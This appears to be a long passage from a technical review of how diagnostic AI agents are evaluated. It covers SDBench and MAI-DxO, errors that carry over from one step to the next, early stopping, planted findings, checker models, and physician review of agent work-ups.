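The judge seems to be the soundest part of the test. Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human participants. They disagreed with the judge's verdict of correct or incorrect in only five cases, and thought it too strict in four of them. But the judge grades only the final diagnosis, so a lucky guess scores the same as a diagnosis reached through a careful work-up.

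Physicians also read 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented, looking for hints it should not have given. They flagged eight but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. With no leaks in 508 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Physicians using SDBench made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate roughly 8% of cases would contain a leak. Even this pessimistic figure is too small to explain MAI-DxO's results. The larger problem is that nobody could check whether an invented result matched the one the patient would have had.

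### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO is the agent that questions the gatekeeper. The five doctors on its panel have different jobs:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could refute it.
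- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel agrees on the next step. It gives a diagnosis only if its certainty is above a threshold. The model estimates this certainty itself, so the stopping rule is only as reliable as that estimate. In one version of the system, the panel also receives the estimated price of its orders and the running total, and can cancel tests to stay within a budget.

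*The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's first announcement of the system, presents this structure as a safety feature. It says that the panel can verify its own reasoning before it proceeds, and that this kind of orchestration makes systems easier to audit. A clinician may well find a debate between named roles easier to follow than one long stream of text. However, the same model plays Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger, so if one fails to consider a disease, the other probably will too.

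The panel can still improve the diagnosis and lower its cost. In one published case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of costs. In its first round with the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

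DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's later paper, describes another example, a patient with scurvy who had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. With the panel, it connected the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test.

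A good early question helped both patients. But the developers picked these examples, and the gatekeeper's answers are always true, whereas a real patient might have denied drinking the hand sanitizer.

### What the scores show

Nori and colleagues compared MAI-DxO with 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists from the US and UK, who had a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians attempted the 56 newest cases through a chat window, spending an average of less than 12 minutes on each. They got 19.9% right, and the best of them got 41% right. On all 304 cases, o3 alone scored 78.6% and MAI-DxO with o3 scored 81.9%.

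The physicians could not use search engines or other outside help, because the cases and their answers are online. Doctors can normally use such help, so this restriction was the most obvious weakness of the comparison.

A newer comparison appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the same day as Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time the generalists could consult reference works. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that they got 36.1% of the journal cases right, while MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 got 83.2%. On a new set of 325 emergency cases, the doctors scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO 80.3%.

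Physicians without reference works scored 22.3% on the journal cases, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), a Polish report. Reference works were therefore worth about 14 percentage points to the doctors. The panel was worth about four to GPT-5, as the figures in DoNews show:

| Who diagnosed the journal cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
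|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference works | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

A difference of four percentage points amounts to 13 more correct diagnoses in 304 cases. Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the underlying model, and the panel mainly makes that model order fewer or cheaper tests.

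Microsoft says that the tests MAI-DxO chose cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests. On the journal cases, that figure is consistent with the results for the version with a budget, but the version that scored 83.2% had higher costs than the physicians.

The further testing that raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.2% cost another $3,189 per case, or nearly $140,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. This might be worth paying if the diagnosis leads to a cure, but much less so if no treatment exists. SDBench doesn't measure how much a correct diagnosis helps the patient, so it can't show which version stops testing at the right point.

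The panel helped some models much more than others. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5.5's score on the journal cases rose from 72% to nearly 87%, while the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to nearly 69%. GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 when both worked alone. A strong model can evidently underperform when given only a short, basic prompt, so some of the panel's benefit may come from better instructions.

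On the emergency cases, the panel did not significantly improve accuracy or cost, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. This matters for oversight because these cases are closer to ordinary hospital work, and a hospital might count Dr. Challenger as a first layer of review. Dr. Challenger's contribution on the harder cases is also unclear, because the versions in the preprint differ in their questions, tests, budget or number of panels, and none removes an individual role.

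Models may have memorised the answers to published cases. MAI-DxO's developers did not look at the 56 newest cases until they had finalised their methods in 2025, and most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. This safeguard is weaker for newer models such as GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, so its training data could include every case in the set. Its modest score without the panel suggests that it was not simply recalling the answers.

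### How much depends on the comparison

MIRA had a much smaller lead over physicians in its evaluation. Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, tested it in a simulated emergency department based on electronic health records. They reported that it got 87.8% of 311 cases right, against 78.1% for physicians, a difference of about 30 cases.

Doctors got 36% of the journal cases right with reference works, 47% of Microsoft's emergency cases and a reported 78% of MIRA's cases. The doctors are unlikely to differ this much in ability, but the cases, working conditions and grading also differed, and these can move the score by 40 points. MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over doctors on the journal cases therefore doesn't show that it is a better agent than MIRA, which led by about 10 points.

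The choice of doctors matters too. A family doctor who suspected one of the diseases in the journal cases would normally refer the patient to a specialist, who would take over the work-up. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists, and they ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. It probably would be for these cases, but a generalist working alone is a realistic comparison for a clinic where the nearest specialist is hours away.

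In a third design, the model does not choose which tests to order. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, gave OpenAI's o1 model the written records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). At triage, o1 was right or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55% (also reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026), a difference of about nine patients.

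The study is good evidence that a model can offer a useful second opinion at triage, when little information is available. But hospital staff had already put the file together, so the study did not test whether the model would collect the right information itself, which a supervisor of a diagnostic agent needs to know.

SDBench tests whether models ask good questions, which is its main advantage over tests that give them a complete patient file. The results suggest that current models ask good questions more often than not, at least when the patient answers clearly.

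### Results that are too reliable

The tests are unrealistic partly because the gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget an operation, misunderstand a question or leave out something embarrassing. According to Spider's Web, the *Science* paper acknowledges that the tests included neither incomplete information from patients nor the analysis of medical images. When the agent orders a CT scan, it receives a written description, so it doesn't have to interpret the images as a radiologist would.

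Invented findings introduce a less obvious distortion. Suppose the woman with chest pain does have the dangerous disease, but her doctors never ran the first test, which misses 10% of the people who have it. The gatekeeper has her diagnosis on file and returns what the test would probably have shown, a positive result. If it does the same for 100 patients with the disease, all 100 test positive, although a real laboratory would have missed 10 of them.

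The most likely test result is a reasonable guess for any one patient, but using it for every patient removes the test errors that make diagnosis hard. An agent that stops after one test therefore looks safer in such a simulation than it would be in a hospital, and an agent that orders a second test to confirm the first gets no credit for its caution. Designers could correct this by having the gatekeeper return false results at realistic rates, but they would need to know the error rate of every test an agent might order.

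Invented results can also be wrong in the other direction. A test that nobody did might have revealed a second disease, or a harmless abnormality that led the doctors to investigate something irrelevant. A gatekeeper that keeps its results consistent with the published case will rarely produce either. Yet doctors face such findings all the time, and an agent that overreacts to them could do a lot of harm.

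The emergency cases come from hospital records, but Libnanews reports that the gatekeeper may generate an answer when a record contains none. Emergency notes are often short, so an agent that asks many questions will probably get many invented answers. If developers marked each invented finding in the log and reported accuracy separately for the episodes that depended on one, an auditor could see how much of a score of 80.3% comes from findings that a hospital recorded.

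Replaying records without inventing results avoids these problems, but an agent that orders a better test than the doctors did gets no result, so it looks worse than it is. The agent probably looks better than it is when a gatekeeper fills every gap with a plausible finding. Running the same agent both ways on the same patients would give a rough range for its actual performance.

### Missing patients

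Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false positives because none of the patients in the journal cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint. This is a large gap, because a doctor in general practice spends much of the day deciding that patients do not have a serious disease.

Two agents can get the same score on a test set made up only of patients with a serious disease, yet raise very different numbers of false alarms in a clinic. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a serious disease, two agents might each find 40 of the 50. If the first also diagnoses a serious disease in 1% of the other 950 patients, it raises about 10 false alarms. If the second does so in 10% of them, it raises 95. The first agent's diagnoses of serious disease are then right about 80% of the time and the second's about 30%, and a clinician who reviews the second agent's work has to sort out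 95 false alarms to find 40 sick patients.

The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they don't fill this gap. According to Libnanews, the full set contains 488 records, of which Microsoft used 325 for the published results and kept 163 for development. All the patients were admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The set excludes people whom doctors examined, reassured and sent home, as well as patients who went straight to intensive care.

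The 488 records come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019. They represent about one in 870 of those stays and reflect the practices of one hospital, and some are now 15 years old.

The set includes only records with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. This makes scoring possible but excludes patients whose illness the doctors never explained. For these patients, an agent should hand the case to a clinician. SDBench has no such patients and no way to defer, so an agent loses nothing by always giving an answer. An agent tuned on these cases may learn to commit to a diagnosis when it should ask for help.

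It is also unclear how well a high score on rare diseases carries over to common ones. An agent that has done well by suspecting scurvy or a hormone-producing tumour might suspect them too often in a clinic where nearly all patients have common conditions. MAI-DxO scored about as well on the emergency cases as on the journal cases, which is mildly reassuring. But its accuracy score would not reflect any harm to patients from unnecessary tests for rare diseases.

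### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

Journals publish clinicopathological cases only after experts have settled the diagnosis, but the diagnoses in hospital records are less dependable. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). With so few cases, the true share needing correction could be from about 11% to 29%.

If 18% of the unreviewed diagnoses are also wrong, an agent that always made the correct diagnosis would score only about 82%, because the judge would mark it wrong whenever the recorded diagnosis was wrong. MAI-DxO's score of 80.3% is just below that level, and GPT-5.5's score of about 85% is above it.

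There are two possible explanations for this. The unreviewed cases may contain fewer errors, for instance because the reviewers started with doubtful ones, and some of the 13 corrections may have been minor. Or the agents may sometimes give the same wrong diagnosis as the record. This is quite plausible, because the doctors ordered tests and wrote notes with their diagnosis in mind. An agent that relies on those tests and notes will tend to reach the same diagnosis, even when it is wrong.

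Punto Informatico reports that Microsoft attributes the panel's lack of effect on emergency cases to gains shrinking near the theoretical maximum. But if many reference diagnoses are wrong, that maximum is partly a result of those errors, and above a certain score the test set can't distinguish a better agent from one that copies the hospital's mistakes.

The same errors would also count against the physicians, who may have been right in some cases that the judge marked wrong. But these errors can't account for a gap of more than 30 points. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO's lead over generalists working alone through a chat window is probably real, even if its exact size isn't known. A fairly cheap way to find out more would be to have clinicians review the other cases without seeing the agent's answers, which might influence them.

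### Tests that hurt nobody

In a simulation, a scan takes no time and a biopsy never causes bleeding. SDBench uses price as a stand-in for these harms because invasive procedures often cost more, but price is a poor measure of harm. A drug that provokes a dangerous allergic reaction may be cheap, while a harmless MRI scan is expensive. SDBench has no equivalent of R, the term for a test's risk in the previous section's threshold rule, so a procedure that injures one patient in a hundred counts the same against the agent as a safe one with the same price.

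Nori and colleagues list other things a practical agent would have to consider, including discomfort, waiting times and whether the hospital can do the test. For emergency patients, waiting time is perhaps the most important of these. If one agent orders four tests together and another orders the same four one at a time, looking at each result before ordering the next, SDBench assigns both the same cost. In a hospital, the second agent might take a day longer, and a patient with a blood clot in the lungs could die before the last result arrived.

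Ordering tests one at a time is sometimes better, as the theory of stopping shows, because an early result can make later tests unnecessary. But a simulation that ignores time favours this approach too much. A designer could correct this by giving each test a realistic delay and making the patient's condition worsen over time. That would also show whether an agent recognizes when treatment must begin before the diagnosis is certain.

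The scoring also treats all errors equally, so missing a heart attack counts the same as missing a harmless rash. An agent with 83% accuracy could be reasonably safe or very dangerous, depending on which diseases it gets wrong. To judge this, a hospital would need a list of the wrong diagnoses and what would have happened to the patient if a doctor had acted on each one.

### No clinician supervising the agent

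Physicians wrote the gatekeeper's rules and the judge's rubric for SDBench, helped design the panel, checked the results and took part as competitors. But in the design that Nori and colleagues describe, none of them supervised the agent, and no one approved an order, questioned the decision to stop or reviewed a diagnosis before it counted. Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model alone, and the planned Boston study of MAI-DxO will again compare the system's assessments with those of independent physicians.

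These evaluations therefore measure what an agent does without oversight, but their results can still show how accurate a reviewer would have to be to improve on the agent. With GPT-5, MAI-DxO got about 253 of the 304 journal cases right and 51 wrong. A reviewer would improve on that only by correcting more wrong diagnoses than the number of right ones they changed to wrong. The share of right diagnoses they spoiled would therefore have to stay below about a fifth of the share of errors they corrected. For a physician who corrects half the errors, that limit is about 10% of the right diagnoses.

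Reviewing the agent's diagnoses would be demanding for doctors who got 36% of these cases right themselves. Accuracy would fall from 83% to 36% if they replaced the agent's diagnosis whenever they disagreed with it, and would stay at 83% if they never replaced it. To be useful, they would have to recognize the cases in which the agent is wrong. That may be easier than solving a case from scratch, but comparing doctors' accuracy with the agent's doesn't measure that skill.

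SDBench already has most of what an oversight experiment needs. The physicians' chat window connects to the same gatekeeper as the agent, so researchers could place a physician between the two who could approve each order and refuse a decision to stop. Another group of physicians could see only the finished file. Because the correct diagnoses are known, researchers could easily calculate both groups' catch rates and false-overturn rates, and no patient would be at risk. The physicians should also be able to question the gatekeeper themselves, which would show how often a reviewer thinks to ask about the operation that the agent missed.

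## Experiments on errors that carry over from one step to the next

Suppose the woman with chest pain has the first test, the result is positive, and the agent misreads it as negative. The probability that she has the dangerous disease should rise from 10% to 50%. The agent instead lowers it to 1.2%, which is below the testing threshold of 2.1%, so it stops testing and sends her home. It never orders the confirmatory test that would have exposed the mistake. A positive confirmatory result multiplies the odds by 95, so it would have raised the estimate from 1.2% to about 54%.

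Misreading a negative result as positive does much less harm. Among 10,000 women like her, 8,200 have a negative first result and 1,800 a positive one. If the agent misreads 2% of all results, it takes 164 negative results for positive and orders the confirmatory test, which comes back negative for nearly all of these women. It also takes 36 positive results for negative and stops testing, which removes the chance to correct the error. Of those 36 women, 18 have the disease. The first test itself misses another 100 sick women, so at this error rate misreading adds fairly little to the total number of missed cases.

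### The arithmetic of step errors

Multiplying the accuracies of an agent's steps, a common way to estimate its reliability, gives the probability that it makes no mistakes. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, that probability is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The share of wrong diagnoses can be lower than the remaining 18%, because an agent can make a mistake and still reach the right diagnosis.

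Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimates how often an episode succeeds if later findings correct earlier errors. If an agent errs in 2% of steps but recovers from half of those errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate over ten steps is about 0.90 (0.99¹⁰) instead of 0.82. The calculation also covers only the steps the agent took, so it overestimates success if the agent leaves out a step it needed. If the agent fails to order the decisive test in one of every ten otherwise flawless episodes, the success rate falls from 0.82 to about 0.74.

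The woman's episode shows why grading the steps separately can mislead. A grader would find only one error, the misreading, because the agent then correctly updated its estimate for a negative result and applied the stopping rule to 1.2%.

An agent can correct many early errors if it keeps testing. In Decision2Care's 546 replayed admissions, the right disease was at the top of the differential in 71.4% of runs on the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. Bao and colleagues counted about 124 cases per run in which the results replaced a wrong leading disease with the right one, and only four in which they replaced the right one with a wrong one. These were real hospital results, and the agent usually ordered the test that guidelines use to make the diagnosis. The experiments below examine what happens when one of those conditions fails.

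### A complete file and a file the agent collects

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, had three versions of Llama 2 diagnose each of 2,400 abdominal pain patients twice. The first time, each model received the complete file. The second time, it received only the history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans. Llama 2 is now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

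| Model | Right with the complete file | Right when collecting the file | Requested a physical examination | Recognised a high laboratory value as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 98.1% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% | 24.1% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when the models had to collect the information themselves, partly because they did not always request the tests they needed. OASST requested pancreatic enzyme tests for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, and diagnosed 44.1% of those patients correctly.

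The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers gave the models each value with its normal range and asked whether the value was low, normal or high. The models often made mistakes like the one in the woman's case.

Hager and colleagues also rearranged the complete files, for example by putting the scans before the laboratory results. This changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points, or nearly 100 of the 538 patients. The largest effects in the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points. No order was best for every disease, so a doctor would have needed to know the diagnosis to choose the best one.

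Newer models do much better. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) extends the same design to 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, and the larger models it tested diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly when they collected the information themselves. Most models still did worse at this than at diagnosing from a complete file. Letting models reason before answering had mixed results, improving the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but reducing that of Qwen3.6.

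Models have probably become less sensitive to presentation too. When Bao and colleagues reordered Decision2Care's options, reworded its questions or changed the format of the record, accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.3 points. But they did not rearrange the medical findings, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect Hager and colleagues measured.

Choosing tests remains a weakness even when the diagnosis is right. GPT-5.4 reached 81% and 82% accuracy on the two sets of published cases that Hsu and colleagues used to evaluate MedAction. Fewer than half of the tests it ordered appeared in the case reports, and it didn't order at least 40% of the tests that the reports listed. These figures aren't error rates, because a case report rarely lists every sensible test.

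An experienced clinician's judgement is more informative. The clinician read 100 of the cases without knowing which model had worked on them. For OpenAI's older o3-mini, the clinician judged 48% of the tests appropriate and 36% redundant. For the small model that Hsu and colleagues trained for this task, the figures were 67% and 18%.

The training experiments also suggest that agents may recover badly from mistakes because they have seen only ideal work-ups, which give them no practice at noticing that they are on the wrong track. Hsu and colleagues first trained a model on work-ups in which every test returned a useful result and led towards the diagnosis. Its accuracy did not improve, and it got stuck when a case departed from the expected path. Adding work-ups with unavailable tests and changes of direction helped.

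Their prompt could cause new errors in a hospital because it instructs the model to consider other diagnoses when a test is unavailable. This is reasonable with old case reports, where a missing test is itself a hint. But if a hospital's scanner is broken, the instruction would push the agent away from a hypothesis for no medical reason.

### Diagnosing before the evidence is sufficient

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) studied early stopping directly in *Ask Before You Diagnose*. Their test, Safe-Psych, uses 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five parts, starting with the presenting symptoms, then the psychiatric history and the examinations. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest part at which there was enough evidence for a diagnosis, or recorded that there never was.

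Nine models then received the notes part by part. After each part, a model could either ask for more information and get the next part, or give a diagnosis and end the episode. When the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, the vast majority of diagnoses came before the point the psychiatrists had marked. When the first part was insufficient, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time.

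Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time. This may be because the models lacked information they needed, although the cases in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

The models diagnosed prematurely partly because the prompt asked them for a diagnosis. Presacan and colleagues therefore also told them to wait for sufficient evidence and to give no diagnosis if it never came. Premature diagnoses became much rarer, but the models then failed to diagnose many patients for whom there was sufficient evidence.

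The same trade-off appeared when the models had the complete note and were allowed to decline to diagnose. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Mistral 3.1 declined more often with these patients, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. The estimates for insufficient notes are rough because only about 9% of the notes were insufficient.

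So a hospital can use a prompt to choose which error it prefers, but it can't count on a prompt to reduce both. More reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate, but it still declined too many cases that had enough evidence.

Psychiatry may be an unusually hard setting because a blood test or scan can rarely settle the diagnosis. The models also received the information in a fixed order. A diagnostic agent has to recognize that information is missing and work out what it is, which is harder than asking for the next page.

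### Planted findings and planted hints

Researchers can measure how far an error spreads by inserting one on purpose. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive results in Decision2Care's cases with normal ones and reran the work-ups, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%. A falsely normal scan would also mislead a good doctor, so the drop mostly shows that the agent relies on the right tests.

The agent's confidence fell as well. It kept only 4.2% of the cases, about 23 per run, and flagged the rest for a clinician. Of some 425 wrong diagnoses, it kept about four. This worked as a safeguard, but it sent almost every patient to a clinician, who would have read the same false results. If the agent had misread true results, the clinician could have found the error by checking the originals.

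When the researchers instead withheld the history, accuracy fell to 59.4%. The agent kept 35.1% of the cases and got 97.5% of those right, so it was good at identifying cases where it had too little information.

The agent coped less well with findings that pointed to a wrong disease. In each of its four confident errors, a single imaging report raised its confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85, above the threshold for review. Without that report, the agent reached the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. Experiments that plant only normal results make a confidence threshold look safer than it is, because normal results lower confidence by removing support for a diagnosis, whereas misleading abnormal results can raise confidence in a wrong one.

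In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated consultations in which GPT-4.1 plays a doctor who talks to a patient for ten turns and can then consult a specialist for five more. The researchers identified the turns at which the doctor's diagnosis changed most, often the second or third with the patient or the first with the specialist. At these turns, they inserted a suggestion to consider a particular area of medicine, either a right one or a wrong one.

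The hints had a large effect in 25 cases where the diagnosis was unstable in both conversations. Without a hint, the doctor got 15 of them right. A wrong hint during the conversation with the patient reduced this to 8, and a wrong hint during the consultation with the specialist reduced it to 10. Right hints in both conversations raised it to 19. With so few cases, the difference between an early and a late hint could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 15 to 8 is less likely to be.

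Accuracy was 44% after one wrong hint and 36% after three. Correct hints also had a drawback, because they made the doctor more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist. The hints stood in for human interventions, so the results are also relevant to live monitoring, where a clinician who interrupts an agent with a mistaken idea may introduce the error that monitoring was meant to prevent.

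In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked AI agents' beliefs during an invented case of a child who suddenly develops severe compulsions after an infection. GPT-4o played a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, who all wrote in one shared record. Over 16 appointments, the researchers repeatedly asked the agents whether the infection had caused the illness. They ran the case three times for each of six orders of specialists.

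The paediatrician's belief depended on the order in which the specialists were seen. A rheumatologist had the most influence when seen early, and a neurologist had the least. Early notes kept shaping the agents' reasoning even when later evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes reduced the effect.

The experiment used one invented case, a child with a condition that real specialists dispute, so it shows that earlier agents influenced later ones but can't show which agents were wrong. Changing the order of the specialists also changed the evidence, because a later specialist could see a test only if an earlier one had ordered it. This makes the effect of the notes harder to isolate, although real work-ups have the same problem.

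The paediatrician considered the infection earlier when the researchers asked for a list of ten diagnoses first. A supervisor who asks an agent for its differential may therefore change that differential. Bao and colleagues avoided this by querying saved copies of each step, separately from the work-up.

Research on agents outside medicine suggests that misreadings stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to their first error. An invented fact caused a visible problem after a median of five steps, compared with 8.5 for a misread observation, though the second figure is based on only ten misreadings. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the agent did not use available evidence that contradicted its error.

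*DUDA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on city data, describes a possible reason. Agents could revise their approach after a program crashed, but they could miss an invalid result when the program ran without crashing. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models in the test, sometimes chose the right kinds of data but left out the indicators needed to tell the competing explanations apart.

For current reasoning models, the strongest evidence is that collecting information is harder than reading a complete file and that models often diagnose too early. The strong order effects were found in Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and the effects of planted hints in GPT-4.1. None of these models reasons at length before answering. These results justify repeating the experiments with newer models, but they don't show how large the effects are in those models.

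### Challengers, second models and second readings

Many medical agents have no procedure for catching their own mistakes. The 2026 review *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* found no explicit error recovery in nine of the systems it compared and only partial recovery in two others.

One remedy is a devil's advocate, like the challenger on MAI-DxO's panel. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) proposes a similar debate to counter "tunnel vision". Moore and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because their agents revised their conclusions most reliably when a moderator or a written prompt presented them with a contradiction.

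But a challenger, like a human reviewer, can also overturn a correct diagnosis. Liu and colleagues' experiment with planted wrong hints shows that this risk is real. Developers should measure how often a challenger overturns correct diagnoses before counting it as a safeguard.

A second model could check the agent's diagnosis instead. If the agent and the checker were each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. If the checker shared 60% of the agent's errors, both would be wrong in 6% of cases, and most of the benefit of checking would be lost.

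Copies of the same model share errors. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the specialist ran on the same model as the doctor. The specialist could still correct the doctor after a wrong hint during the conversation with the patient, but only eight of the 25 final diagnoses were right.

A larger test comes from MIRA-v2, a version of MIRA that can run on a hospital's own servers. It works up each case five times and sends the case to a clinician if the diagnoses disagree too much. On the 546 admissions that Bao and colleagues used, this caught between 83% and 89% of its errors, depending on the language model. In the errors it missed, the work-ups largely agreed on a wrong diagnosis, so agreement doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right.

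A model from another company may not be independent either. Decision2Care and the three versions of MIRA-v2 used four different models, but all four systems got more than 98% of the appendicitis cases right and at most 54% of the pneumonia cases.

Different models may also make the same kind of mistake. Decision2Care gave 144 wrong diagnoses for patients with an inflamed gallbladder, and 103 of them were gallstones without inflammation. Hager and colleagues had found the same error two years earlier in Meditron, a medical model that gave this answer for most such patients. Ambiguous records may explain part of the overlap. A hospital choosing a checker should count how many of the agent's errors the checker catches, because the checker's own accuracy doesn't measure this.

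Some checkers that grade the reasoning may miss the kind of error in the woman's case. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) planted faults in written chains of reasoning and measured how far the quality ratings fell. Irrelevant steps, or steps from another question, lowered the rating by 27% to 51%. Changing a number or removing a key point lowered it by only 4% to 7%. Because one changed number can reverse a diagnosis, a grader that deducts so little for it is mostly rewarding tidy reasoning.

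*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) instead has the checker assess whether the evidence is sufficient, to help decide which cases a clinician reviews. This could catch an agent that stops too early. It would not catch the error in the woman's case if the checker read the agent's summary, where the first test is negative and the disease looks very unlikely.

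Rereading the original results before stopping is the most promising of these remedies, at least for misread findings. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, planted false facts in an agent's memory and followed them to the end of a long dialogue. In 267 cases the agent's answer became wrong. Restoring the one true fact corrected 209 of these answers. Of the 58 that stayed wrong, all but three did so because of chance or effects that also occurred in a control run.

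Those agents only had to answer questions from memory. A diagnostic agent that corrects a misreading may still lack the results of tests it would have ordered had it read correctly the first time. The second reading must therefore come before the agent stops, while it can still order those tests. In the woman's case, the second reading would restore the estimate to 50%, and the agent would order the confirmatory test.

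A few lines of ordinary software can serve as the second reader for laboratory values. Comparing each value with its normal range would have avoided the misreadings that Hager and colleagues found, but imaging reports need a language model or a person to interpret them. Early notes influenced the agents in *Ask WhAI*, so it would be sensible to hide the agent's notes from the second reader until that reader has interpreted the report.

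### What a reviewer needs to find an early error

The woman's finished file contains a negative first test, a probability of 1.2% and a decision to stop that follows the rule. To find the error, a reviewer has to compare the laboratory's report with the agent's reading of it. The agent's summary is not enough, because every later entry is consistent with the mistake.

The reviewer also needs a list of the rejected hypotheses, each with the result that led the agent to reject it. In the woman's case, the list would show that the estimated probability of the dangerous disease fell from 10% to 1.2% after a single test, which makes that test the obvious one to check. Without the list, the reviewer has to read the whole episode, because a misreading may occur many steps before the first visible problem.

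Tests that the agent did not order are the hardest to display, because an agent that writes its reasoning as text can show only the tests mentioned in that text. Decision2Care orders a test when it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that the test is needed. It also records probabilities below 0.5, so a reviewer can see which tests it nearly ordered. For tests missing from its menu, the reviewer needs a separate list, such as the tests that guidelines recommend for the patient's complaint.

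Bao and colleagues tried a review of this kind on Decision2Care's predictions of which patients would die. Three intensive-care clinicians each reviewed 72 cases with access to every record, whereas the agent had read a median of 54% of the records. In 91% of the 216 reviews, the clinicians found that the agent had read every essential record. They made their own prediction before each review, which took a median of 3.4 minutes, and the review took another 1.2 minutes.

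They could check the unread records because the hospital had already created them, whereas the woman's confirmatory test has no result to check.

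## Simulated consultations reviewed by a physician afterwards

Google's g-AMIE, a restricted version of its AMIE system, covers only the early part of an episode of care. It takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician reviews both before the patient sees either. Nobody has taken blood or started treatment at this point, so if the reviewer finds a gap in the file, a colleague can still go back and ask the patient the missing question.

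### AMIE without a reviewer

Google first tested AMIE working on its own. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. Actors trained to play patients went through each scenario by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists saw no clear difference between AMIE and the physicians in how often they invented statements or how well they advised on escalating care. A reviewer would need to watch for invented statements and poor escalation advice.

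AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the physicians'. When AMIE diagnosed the same patients from the physicians' transcripts, it did about as well as with its own, and still better than the physicians. This suggests that both had collected about equally useful information and that AMIE's advantage came from interpreting it. That is encouraging for later review, because the reviewer has about as much information as if a colleague had conducted the consultation.

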